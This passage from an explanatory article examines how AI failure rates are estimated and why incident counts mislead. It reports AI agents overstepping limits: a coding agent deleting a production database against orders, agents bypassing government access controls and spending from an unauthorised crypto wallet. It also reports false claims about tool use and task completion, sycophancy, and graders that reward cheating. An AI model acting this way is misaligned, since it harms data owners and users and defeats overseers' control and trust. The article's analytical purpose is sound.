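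The replay predicted the rates themselves less well. For GPT-5.4, it correctly forecast a large rise in false statements about tools, from 65 per 100,000 replies under GPT-5.2 to about 198, and the real figure was 207. But it forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The real figure was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which better engineering might remove.

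Outsiders can use the same method with public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that users of older ChatGPT models agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. On average, the resulting rates were within a factor of about three of the real ones. The method worked much worse for six behaviours related to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task, with errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. That is unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, while an agent may call its tools hundreds of times.

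Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replaying one million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. People may first learn of such a failure when it causes an incident.

### Incidents without an attacker

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too sycophantic without any attacker being involved. It began to roll the update back three days after releasing it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had held sycophancy in check. The usual tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on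 a release measured sycophancy.

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database, which holds the live data an application depends on. The user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, had told it to make no further changes. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Nobody had planted an instruction to delete anything. The agent had access to the live data, and its instructions were the only safeguard, so Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. The lack of other safeguards explains why the deletion was possible, but not why the agent issued the command. The agent later wrote that it had panicked, but a model generates such explanations in the same way as any other text, so they are weak evidence of a cause.

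OpenAI has published the longest series of incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page by 16 October 2026. Most took place in May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. Researchers call all of these misalignment, meaning that a model fails to follow instructions or does something its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted.

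An agent working on a research task bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Its written reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. Another agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". According to Forlini, both agents were pursuing their assigned tasks, not following an attacker's instructions.

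Training is probably part of the cause. Forlini reports that the automated grader in the hospital case marked some of the agent's responses correct and others incorrect, without consistently flagging its conduct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has argued that when graders overlook cheating, they reward it and make it more likely next time. This is plausible, but the case reports describe only what happened and cannot show how the agents would have behaved after different training.

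At least some of these incidents occurred in OpenAI's own training or testing, so they are poor evidence of how often customers' agents do the same. They still affected outsiders. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

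Court filings provide the largest count of a single kind of failure. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI, typically citations of cases that do not exist. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025. The lawyers and litigants had usually wanted help with a document, and they filed ordinary hallucinations without checking them. The database covers only court decisions, so it leaves out inventions that a lawyer removed before filing or that nobody noticed.

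### Why incidents give no failure rate

A single confirmed incident proves that a failure can happen under the conditions in which it occurred. To turn a count of incidents into a rate, one also has to know how many opportunities there were and how many failures went unreported. The expected number of published incidents is

published incidents = N · r · d

where N is the number of uses, r is the failure rate and d is the share of failures that someone detects and publishes. Readers usually know only the left-hand side. In this invented example, three very different products each produce ten published incidents:

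| | Product A | Product B | Product C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Failure rate | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Failures | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Share detected and published | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Published incidents | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In OpenAI's case, clearly not every incident becomes public. *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) describes undisclosed attacks that outside researchers found, including some on Australian government sites. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). One case can affect many organisations, so the 19 cases on the list are not a count of the organisations affected, and the difference does not mean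 that more than 80 cases were missing.

The share also depends on company policy. After the press exposed another undisclosed case, OpenAI acknowledged that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The company had previously treated misalignment largely as a research question. It has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. If the monitoring works, the number of known incidents could rise even as the agents become safer.

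Comparing companies by their reported incidents is just as risky. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's recent system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. The difference may reflect what each company chose to publish, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often. The compilers cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch.

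Better incident reports would still help explain failures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) compares such reports with investigations of human error, which look beyond the unsafe act to the conditions that preceded it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats enforcement as one of the main design choices. Compulsory reporting would raise d but would not supply N.

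A usable default failure rate would need:

- a unit of use, such as one reply or one agent task, and the number of such uses in a stated period;
- a random sample of those uses, drawn without regard to complaints or known incidents;
- a definition of failure fixed in advance, with people checking some of the outputs that the judge passed as well as those it flagged;
- enough of each input to set aside attacks and harmful requests;
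- a record of the model version, standing instructions and tools, since the rate can change with any of them.

For agents, the record would also have to include each action and its effect. The sample would have to be large enough, by the rule of three, for the failure being measured.

Williams and colleagues meet several of these conditions for ordinary chat. But they work for OpenAI, used an OpenAI model as the judge, and did not separate attacks and harmful requests from the rest. Their traffic figures also leave out Codex and business accounts, where an agent's mistake could damage real files and systems. Outside auditors with access to the companies' logs could repeat the count and include Codex and business accounts. Full Fact reports that the head of Microsoft AI told the BBC there was now broad agreement that AI companies should submit to independent auditors.
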